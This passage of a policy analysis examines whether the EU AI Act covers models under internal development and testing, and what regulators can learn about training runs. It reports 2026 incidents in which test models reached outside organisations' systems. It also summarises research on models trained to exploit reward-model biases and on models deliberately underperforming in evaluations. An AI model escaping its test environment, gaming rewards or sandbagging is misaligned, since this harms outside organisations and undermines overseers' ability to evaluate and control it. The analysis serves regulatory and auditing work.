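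Suppose the company finishes the model and uses it only in its Californian offices, to write code for the next one. The Act probably doesn't apply, because nobody in the EU uses the system or its output, and the company has not supplied the model to anyone there. Recital 97 doesn't change this, since putting a system into service also means supplying it for use in the EU. If the Act did apply, the research exceptions would not protect the company, because the work serves a product and the model is already in use. Giving access to engineers in Dublin might bring the model under the Act, but the company could avoid this by blocking access from its European offices, which would be far cheaper than changing how it trains the model.

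A bolder argument could also cover the Californian company. If its internal system helps to create the next model, that model could count as an output of the system, which Europeans would use when they bought access. Pistillo does not go this far. His example is a company that shares research results with its own staff in the EU. The bolder argument is also too broad, because it would cover almost any AI tool that a foreign exporter uses to make its products.

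Release to a few selected customers is the easiest of the three cases to classify. The Act covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays, and sets no minimum number of customers. Giving one bank in Frankfurt access would therefore be enough to place the model on the EU market. If all the customers are in the United States, the model is not on the EU market, although the Act may still cover a system built on it if someone uses that system's output in the EU. Giving outside safety testers in Europe access is harder to classify, because the developer is supplying the model to another organisation but is arguably still testing it.

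These rules can favour developers that keep their models secret. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to vetted users, and Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models* notes that guidance on systemic risks recommends such staged access to reduce them. Yet a developer that follows this advice takes on a provider's full duties as soon as the first European customer gets access, while one that keeps an equally capable model to itself may have none.

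### The incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached outside organisations' systems. Senior Commission officials responded in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

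It was not even clear whether developers had to report such events. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report on the event that affected Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models and datasets. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving the software service RubyGems. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

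In October the AI Office began to use its powers on the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the Commission had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. She had said earlier that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns how companies conduct tests, which Article 2(8) appears to exclude.

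*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission then asked for more details: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) relays in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced a formal case or found that either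 company had broken the law.

### The case for applying the Act

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. An unnamed Commission official, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the testing environment and has an impact on the EU market. The Hugging Face incident had such an impact because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

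The comparison is good as far as the exclusion's purpose goes. Legislators can exempt experiments because they expect the consequences to stay inside the laboratory, and that reason no longer holds once an experiment harms someone else. The wording of Article 2(8) also partly supports the Commission, since the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an accident.

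But Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act contains no trigger based on effects. It lists placing on the market, putting into service, use in the EU and use of a system's output there. South Korea's AI Basic Act does apply on the basis of effects, and international law would probably have allowed the EU to write a similar rule. The provision on outputs also fits poorly, because the victim of an intrusion does not "use" the output of the system that caused it.

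The Commission would do better to argue that risk assessment failed during internal research than to argue that an escape is a release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as such a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic already have systemic-risk models on the EU market, and the duties for those models cover risks from their development. If the model under test was a new version of one already on sale, the Commission could argue under its lifecycle interpretation that both versions are the same model, because they come from the same pre-training run. The company would then have been a provider with duties throughout the test, and the effects in Europe would be evidence that it had failed to meet them.

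Whether the Act covers an unreleased model depends on the model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is outside the Act. She cites OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident to an "internal-only research model". If OpenAI's staff in the EU used this model for their work, Pistillo's routes for internal deployment might apply. But if the model existed only for research and had its own pre-training run, the Commission's argument would be much weaker.

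### The case for leaving testing out

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. He thinks the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

The definitions support Scannell, because placing on the market and putting into service both involve *supply*, which ordinarily means something a company does on purpose. A developer that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. The exclusion in Article 2(8) would also lose its point if it ended whenever a test went wrong, because a developer could not know in advance whether the Act covered its work. Legal certainty matters especially here because the Commission can impose large fines. If the legislature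 overlooked the problem, Scannell's side can say that the legislature should fix it.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act is product legislation built around events such as placing a product on the market. He compares this to EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent a model's escape.

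Under Scannell's reading, other laws would still apply to harm that developers cause during tests. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But such laws deal with harm after it happens, whereas the AI Act is supposed to make developers assess the risk beforehand. His reading is also hard to reconcile with the notification duty, which can apply before release, and with Article 55's reference to development. It also does not settle what happens when staff are already using the model that the company is testing.

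### What a court would have to decide

The dispute will reach the EU's courts only if the Commission takes a decision against one of the companies and the company challenges it. The judges would first need to know which models the companies were testing. They would have to establish whether anyone had used those models for ordinary work, whether any of that use took place in the EU, and whether the models shared a pre-training run with a product already on sale there.

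The judges' main question would then be whether Article 2(8) stops applying at release to customers, at first internal use, or when a test affects people outside the company. They would also have to decide whether recital 97 can bring a model under the Act even though Article 2(1) mentions only placing it on the market, and whether Article 55 creates duties during training or only lets the AI Office review the training after release.

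The Commission could win on narrow or broad grounds. If the court held that the duties cover the development of any model that later reaches the EU market, the AI Office could examine the training decisions of companies that sell in Europe, but not those of companies that stay out. If it held that effects in the EU are enough, the Act could apply to a developer with no European customers, though only after an incident. If the companies won, the AI Office would have to rely on what they must disclose at release and anything more they volunteered. A developer with a risky model would also have another reason to use it internally for longer before selling it in Europe.

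## What can a foreign regulator find out about a training run?

A foreign regulator can learn a lot about a training run if the developer cooperates, but otherwise little more than roughly how much compute it used. The AI Office depends on developers' cooperation for most of the leading models, because it can't send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre without permission. The table lists its six sources of information, from the most dependent on the developer to the least.

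| Source | Data | Architecture | Compute | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reports | Main categories and sources | Outline, often confidential | The developer's own figure | Outline, often confidential |
| Documents on demand | Origin and selection, in more detail | Full description | Figure and supporting records | Full description |
| Evaluation with access to the model | Traces | Visible in the weights | Only the part that depends on model size | Traces |
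| Whistleblowers | Whatever the person has seen | Same | Same | Same |
| Tests of the released model | Passages the model has memorised | Very little | Very little | Some effects, such as refusals |
| Outside signs, such as chip purchases | Nothing | Nothing | A rough total for a site | Nothing |

### The developer's own reports

The regulator does not have to request the public summary of training content, the notifications for systemic-risk models, or the reports from signatories of the Code of Practice. Providers submit the notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission.

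A developer can meet these duties while revealing little. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code specifies the steps at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is OpenAI's published report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so it had to decide how to score refusals in tests of the model's abilities. It counted them as successes, assuming the model could have done the task.

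Martino Lena thinks that choice is defensible because it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. But a developer that scored refusals as failures would report a lower figure for a model that gave the same answers. An official comparing the two reports would learn more about the companies' scoring rules than about their training.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgments occur, and require every developer to state what it decided at each. This would make the reports easier to compare and stop developers from leaving out a decision by treating it as a technical detail, but it would not show whether their statements were true.

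### Estimating compute from the developer's figures

The compute threshold for systemic-risk models also relies on what developers report. Compute is easy to estimate for anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. This explains the rule of thumb used earlier for Olmo 3:

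training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so an error of 12% in the token count could put it in the wrong legal class.

The smaller run is close enough to the threshold that post-training could push it over, because the threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A regulator that knew a model had 400 billion parameters, but not that it used only 100 billion for each token, would overestimate the compute fourfold.

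These details matter mainly for companies close to the threshold, because the AI Office would need their records to be sure which duties apply.

### Documents on demand

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may request the documentation that providers must keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply with the AI Act. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

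This is the AI Office's broadest source of information about development choices. Beyond the standard documentation, the Office could probably ask for the log of a training run or the inventory of datasets behind a public summary, if it explained why it needed them.

However, the regulator has to know what to ask for. An official who has never heard of an abandoned training run is unlikely to request the file on it. The developer also selects and describes the documents, and the threat of a fine deters false answers only if someone might discover that they are false. Sometimes the developer's own government can forbid it to answer, as China long did with the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York.

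Article 91 applies only to providers, so the AI Office cannot use it to question a company that has kept all its models off the EU market.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Accounts differ on what it asked.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen described two sets of questions that the European Commission had sent to AI developers. In the first set, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not send this set to other such developers because it had already been in close contact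 with them. The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a broader description from a Commission spokesman, who said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The two versions may be compatible. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, which gives him direct experience of the process but also an interest in protecting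 his clients.

The copyright questions concern a development choice, the training data. None of these accounts mentions specific questions about architecture or compute. Putting data first is sensible, because the AI Office can detect a missing data summary by looking for the document, and few other breaches can be detected without technical work.

Little is publicly known about the answers. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission was assessing in December were about the testing incidents. If a company ignores one of the August requests, the Commission can send a second and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv.

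*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies that have not signed the Code of Practice should expect more of these letters and will have to answer in more detail under the Commission's guidelines. Meta, the best-known developer among them, may therefore disclose more about its training than its competitors do.

### Evaluation with access to the model

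The AI Office can also examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model to check whether a provider complies, but only if the information from Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

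The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission to demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran.

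A regulator with these powers could learn almost everything about a model's architecture. The file of weights shows how many parameters the model has and how they fit together, and the code that runs the model shows how information moves through it. An evaluator could therefore check most of the developer's description of the architecture, if the developer handed over the right model.

Training compute is harder to determine from the weights, because they show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, and the formula requires both. Two models with the same architecture can have files of the same size even if one was trained on ten times as much data. The evaluators would still need the training records to calculate the compute.

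Training data is even harder for a regulator to examine. The regulation's list of the kinds of access that may be granted does not mention training datasets, the computers used for training or intermediate versions of the model. The list is open-ended, and the AI Office might obtain these through Article 91 instead. But a developer could argue that Article 92 covers only the model, not the texts it was trained on.

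Neither article mentions entering a developer's offices or questioning its engineers. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. In the United States, such teams would need at least the companies' consent.

Legal power still matters, because voluntary access depends on what a developer wants at the time. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Yet Martino Lena notes that the company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, before release.

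### Who would carry out the evaluations

The AI Office has few people for this work, though counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole Office. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

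Even the highest of these figures is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received the August requests. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The New York Times found that the AI Office was also still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Outside experts can help, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the scientific panel has 60 members. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but it could rule out some of the people with the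 most experience of testing advanced models.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. With its current staff, it has little choice. The drawback is that developers near the compute threshold, whose own estimates determine which rules apply to them, would receive the least scrutiny.

### Whistleblowers

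An employee can report things that no official would think to request, such as a cancelled run, a dataset missing from the documentation, or the reason managers overruled a safety team. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting channel for people who work with model providers. It has separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on the models.

A good tip would make Article 91 much more useful, because the AI Office could ask a company for one named file instead of everything relevant to its training data. But the person who sends the tip may see only a small part of the project. At a large developer, someone who filters data may know nothing about the compute budget or the architecture.

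Most of the people with useful knowledge also live outside the EU, where European law can do little to stop an employer from dismissing them. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but it does not mention foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco therefore takes a greater risk by reporting to an EU regulator than by reporting to the state's attorney general.

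The need for such channels became clear after the Hugging Face incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

### Tests of the released model

Once a model is on sale, a regulator can test it through an ordinary account without the developer's help. Researchers call this black-box testing because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It suits checking compliance with product rules but reveals much less about how the developer built the model.

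Training data is a partial exception, because a model that can recite a long passage was almost certainly trained on it. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that most models have not memorised most books. A regulator who finds that a model cannot recite a book therefore learns almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

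Statistical tests look for subtler signs that a model has seen a text before. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method involves training many comparison models on different selections of text to see how a model's predictions change when a particular text is in the training data. It worked better than chance, but under practical conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too weak to prove that a developer used a particular document. Training comparison copies of a leading model would also be extremely expensive for a regulator.

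Training methods can be just as hard to detect from outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with a planted flaw and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it learned to pursue high scores even when this made its answers worse for users.

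Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. One team's failure does not prove that black-box testing can never work, but the result suggests that a regulator should ask for the training data as well as the model.

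Even a regulator with access to a model may be unable to tell whether it is underperforming on purpose in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models with black-box tests, measurements of internal activity and further training, but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an evaluator who relied on it would accuse some innocent developers.

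The second experiment gives the AI Office a reason to insist on access to weights, because evaluators can't count on having an ordinary account that lets them retrain the model. It also gives the office a reason to be cautious about the evaluation results in a developer's report, since even an honest developer may have misjudged what its model can do.

### Outside signs

A regulator that gets no cooperation can still look at physical evidence. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chip sales, building permits, power connections and satellite images of cooling equipment give some idea of a data centre's size.

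Suppose an observer learns that a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that they ran for 90 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the observer assumes that they achieved 40% of their maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 total operations. The chips would have passed that threshold at any rate above about 13%, well below the assumed 40%.

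But the outside evidence gives only a total for the building, while the law applies to the compute used for a particular model. The observer can't tell whether that total went to one training run. The same chips could have trained four models with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the threshold, or spent most of the period running models for customers or doing small experiments.

This method can be accurate to within a factor of two when the purpose of the chips is known, as it is for Olmo 3. Under the same assumptions about speed and use, the model's 47 days of pre-training on about 1,024 chips give an estimate of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with roughly 10^24 from its size and data. An estimate this accurate is good enough to recognise one of the largest runs in the world, but not to decide whether a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP belongs in the stricter class.

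Outside signs are therefore most useful for deciding whom to question. If a company reports no systemic-risk model but operates a site where it could train several, the AI Office has a reason to ask what the site does. The site's electricity use would not show what data the company trained on, including whether it used pirated books.

### Checking a developer's claims about training

Technical verification could reduce a regulator's need to trust the developer. One method is to repeat a small part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's weights at intervals) and a record of the data used between them. A checker picks one interval, trains the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they match closely, the developer's account of that interval is probably correct.

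*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that takes less computation and can be used alongside this one. A model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it, so the checker can test whether a checkpoint shows this small advantage on the data that the developer says the model was trained on just before the checkpoint was saved. In experiments on small language models, the paper's procedures caught a wide variety of false claims about training data.

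The method has practical limits at the scale of the leading models. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated interval rarely gives exactly the same weights. The checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. Repeating 1% of the run in the previous example would occupy 1,000 of the same chips for nine days. The checker would also need the training data, which companies guard closely and may not have the right to share.

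Other proposals would collect evidence from the hardware or from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches that states could eventually use to check rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. These approaches could show what the chips were computing, which satellite images can't. But some of the technology still has to be built or thoroughly tested, and it would have to go into data centres that the EU does not control.

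For now, the AI Office's most realistic option is to ask developers to keep better records, including checkpoints and a fixed list of the training data in the order it was used. It would have to ask early, because a developer that deletes its checkpoints after a run cannot recreate them without repeating much of the training. If the Act's duties apply only once a model is on the market, the evidence the AI Office needs for verification may no longer exist by then.

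## When does market access give a developer reason to change its training?

A developer has reason to change its training for a foreign regulator when the change costs less than either leaving the market or making a separate model for it. Whether a separate model would cost more depends heavily on the stage of development at which the developer can comply.

In other industries, companies have often changed their products worldwide to suit the EU. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) first set out the theory behind such cases. EU standards can spread without treaties or other governments' help because companies that sell in Europe often prefer to follow one strict standard everywhere. *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023), a defence of the theory from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, gives the example of Apple, which decided to drop its own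 iPhone connector everywhere because of EU rules on chargers.

Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act* that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, sometimes including cases in which EU law simply applies to a foreign company. A Californian developer that documents a model because it sells it in France is only obeying the law. The Brussels effect begins when the company extends the EU's standard to customers elsewhere. With training, compliance and the Brussels effect are hard to separate, because a developer that has only one model can't follow a rule on pre-training for its French users alone.

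### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions that must all hold. The regulator needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to write strict rules. Its targets must be inelastic, meaning they can't easily move out of its reach. The product must be non-divisible, meaning companies lose by making different versions for different markets.

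The EU's market is large, but its share of AI sales is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung put it at 15% or more of the world total, based on the EU's share of world GDP in 2021, and cite other methods that gave 20% to 22%. The Centre for European Reform argues that a market's imports matter more than its economic size, and that Europe accounts for about 30% of the world's services imports. Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. But these are mature consumer businesses, and an AI developer that sells mainly to American companies would lose less by leaving the EU market.

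Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, find that the EU easily meets the second condition, because it hired AI experts early and has decades of experience with product-safety law. That experience helps the EU more with writing rules than with checking compliance, because the AI Office has only a few dozen safety specialists and no independent access to training data. Data protection enforcement is a discouraging precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

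Almada and Radu judge the AI Act stricter than other countries' practices on systemic-risk models, but few of its duties for those models dictate how a developer trains. A company could apply most of them in every country without changing its training.

Bradford calls consumer markets inelastic because consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave. A training run is as mobile as capital, because a developer can rent chips in many countries, but the EU avoids this problem by attaching its rules to sales in Europe. The Centre for European Reform adds that a manufacturer that finds EU rules too onerous can ship its goods to another market, whereas a digital company usually serves the other markets already, so it loses its European revenue if it leaves. This argument is weaker for AI when computing is scarce, because a developer that leaves Europe can use the freed chips to serve customers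 elsewhere.

Bradford considers non-divisibility the most important part of the theory and describes several forms of it. It can be legal, as when companies can't complete a global merger in only one country, technical, as when a company can't separate Europeans' data from everyone else's, or economic, as when two production lines cost too much. Almada and Radu expect the economic form to be strong in AI. Most companies build their products on a few very large models that they could not afford to copy, and even the owners of those models might find a separate European version too expensive. The cost would depend on which part of the model has to differ.

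### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the company's decision into two steps. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it sells the EU-compliant version everywhere when this inequality holds for its business outside the EU:

revenue from the compliant version − running cost of compliance > revenue from the other version − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of duplication

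Making a separate version for one market is expensive if the versions split early in development, since the developer may need a second pre-training run, but splitting them late can cost very little. Tesla, for example, reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

The cost of compliance also matters. Some of it is fixed. A company that has set up a risk management system for Europe, for example, can apply it elsewhere for little more. Other costs grow with the number of customers. If a rule required people to supervise a model's output, applying it worldwide would mean hiring many more supervisors. Fixed costs make worldwide compliance more likely if a company stays in the European market, but they also make staying less attractive. Nagrath (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and potential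 fines could deter American investment in AI.

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in August 2022, before ChatGPT and while the AI Act was still a draft, that large companies would stay in the EU. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) made the same forecast. So far, this has held for the leading American developers. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories of the Code of Practice.

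They also thought a worldwide effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final law covered these models and whether complying required changes to pre-training. The law covers them but seldom requires changes to pre-training, so the reason they gave for expecting a strong effect mostly does not apply.

Their expectation that other governments would copy parts of the Act has proved less accurate. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that, apart from Peru, whose AI laws lack strong oversight, only Canada and Brazil are drafting similar frameworks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, with its domestic agents and compute threshold, is arguably another partial example.

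It is too early to judge their predictions about high-risk systems such as hiring tools, because the rules for those systems start to apply only in December 2027. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* notes that further obligations will take effect as late as 2030.

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of data on 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cited the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation sees this as a Brussels effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based". But a company can cite the Act without changing how it trains AI, and some of these companies may only use AI built by others.

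### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns a worldwide profit of 20 on a turnover of 40, in billions of dollars for one year. The regulated market, which could be the EU, brings in 4 of that profit. A new rule makes the model less useful and cuts profit by a fraction *d* wherever the company uses the compliant version. Pre-training a separate model for the regulated market costs 1. If the company obeys the law, it has three options:

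- Comply worldwide, at a cost of 20*d*
- Make a separate model, at a cost of 1 + 4*d*
- Withdraw from the market, at a cost of 4

Worldwide compliance is cheaper than a separate model when 20*d* is less than 1 + 4*d*, which means *d* is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A separate model is cheaper than withdrawal when 1 + 4*d* is less than 4, which means *d* is below 75%.

Now suppose the company can comply in post-training instead, by adding a separate layer of training for the regulated market at a cost of 0.02. It would then comply worldwide only if 16*d* were less than 0.02.

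| How the company can make a separate version | Comply worldwide | Make a separate version | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run, costing 1 | *d* below 6.25% | 6.25% to 75% | Above 75% |
| Post-training layer, costing 0.02 | *d* below 0.125% | 0.125% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

How a company responds to a rule that cuts profit by 2% depends on the stage of training at which it can comply. If it can comply only in pre-training, worldwide compliance costs 0.4 and a separate model costs 1.08, so the company changes its model for everyone. If a post-training layer is enough, a separate version costs only 0.1, so the company makes one and customers elsewhere see no change.

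Rules that constrain pre-training are therefore harder to confine to one market. A regulator that wants to influence development worldwide would do best with a mild rule of this kind. If a harsher rule raised *d* to 10%, the company would build a separate model and keep training its main one as before. A regulator that only wants to protect its own residents has less reason to interfere with pre-training.

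The size of the business also matters. If profit doubled in every market while a second pre-training run still cost 1, the company would comply worldwide only below about 3.1%. The regulated market's share of the business would not change, but its rules would have less influence elsewhere.

The result is different for rules that make training more expensive without making the model worse. The Olmo Hybrid design described earlier matched the older design's accuracy on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, so a developer that had to use the older design would need about 54% more. If the normal run costs 1, a ban on the new design would add roughly 0.54 to the cost of a single worldwide model, while training a separate model with the older design would add about 1.54. The company would rather comply worldwide, unless the money and time it lost would have bought a noticeably better model.

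### When a fine is cheaper

The company could also break the rule and keep selling its model. For large providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be 1.2 here. If the company is certain that it will receive exactly one maximum fine and face no other consequences, the fine is cheaper than worldwide compliance once *d* exceeds 6%. The fine is cheaper than a separate pre-trained model once *d* exceeds 5%, so above 6% it is the cheapest option. At *d* = 10%, for example, the fine costs 1.2, a separate model 1.4 and worldwide compliance 2.

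If a post-training layer is enough, the company would prefer to comply until *d* reached 29.5%. The same fine therefore deters breaches of behaviour rules much better than breaches of pre-training rules.

The regulator's position is worse if the fine is uncertain. With a one-in-four chance of a fine, the expected cost falls to 0.3, and breaking a pre-training rule becomes worthwhile once *d* exceeds 1.5%. Low odds are realistic for many pre-training rules because training data is the hardest thing for a regulator to check. But a regulator can raise the cost by fining the company again. Two certain fines would cost 2.4, and if *d* were below 35%, a separate model would be cheaper than paying them. An order to leave the market after the fine would bring the total to 5.2, more than the cost of withdrawing at the start.

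### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out delay, which may be the largest loss for a developer racing its competitors. Suppose that compliance delays each release by one month. A worldwide delay loses a twelfth of 20, or about 1.67. A separate model costs 1 and loses about 0.33 from the month's delay in the regulated market, so the company prefers it even if the rule doesn't damage the product. But the separate model may take longer to build. If it arrives three months late and worldwide compliance causes no delay, the company will comply worldwide for any *d* up to almost 12%. These figures also assume that customers wait, but some would switch to a competitor and stay there.

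Siegmann and Anderljung assume for simplicity that a product that meets EU rules also meets everyone else's, but rules may conflict. If one government required developers to remove material that another required them to keep, no single model could satisfy both, and the company would have to make two or leave one of the markets. Even without such a conflict, Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a strict reading of the EU's requirement for high-risk systems to reflect local conditions could force companies to train separately on European data. Similarly, the Centre for European Reform notes that data protection regulators have made it harder to transfer Europeans' data abroad, so global services have to treat it differently. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to compete through their AI rules, which may lead to agreements within clubs of like-minded countries but also pushes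 towards isolation.

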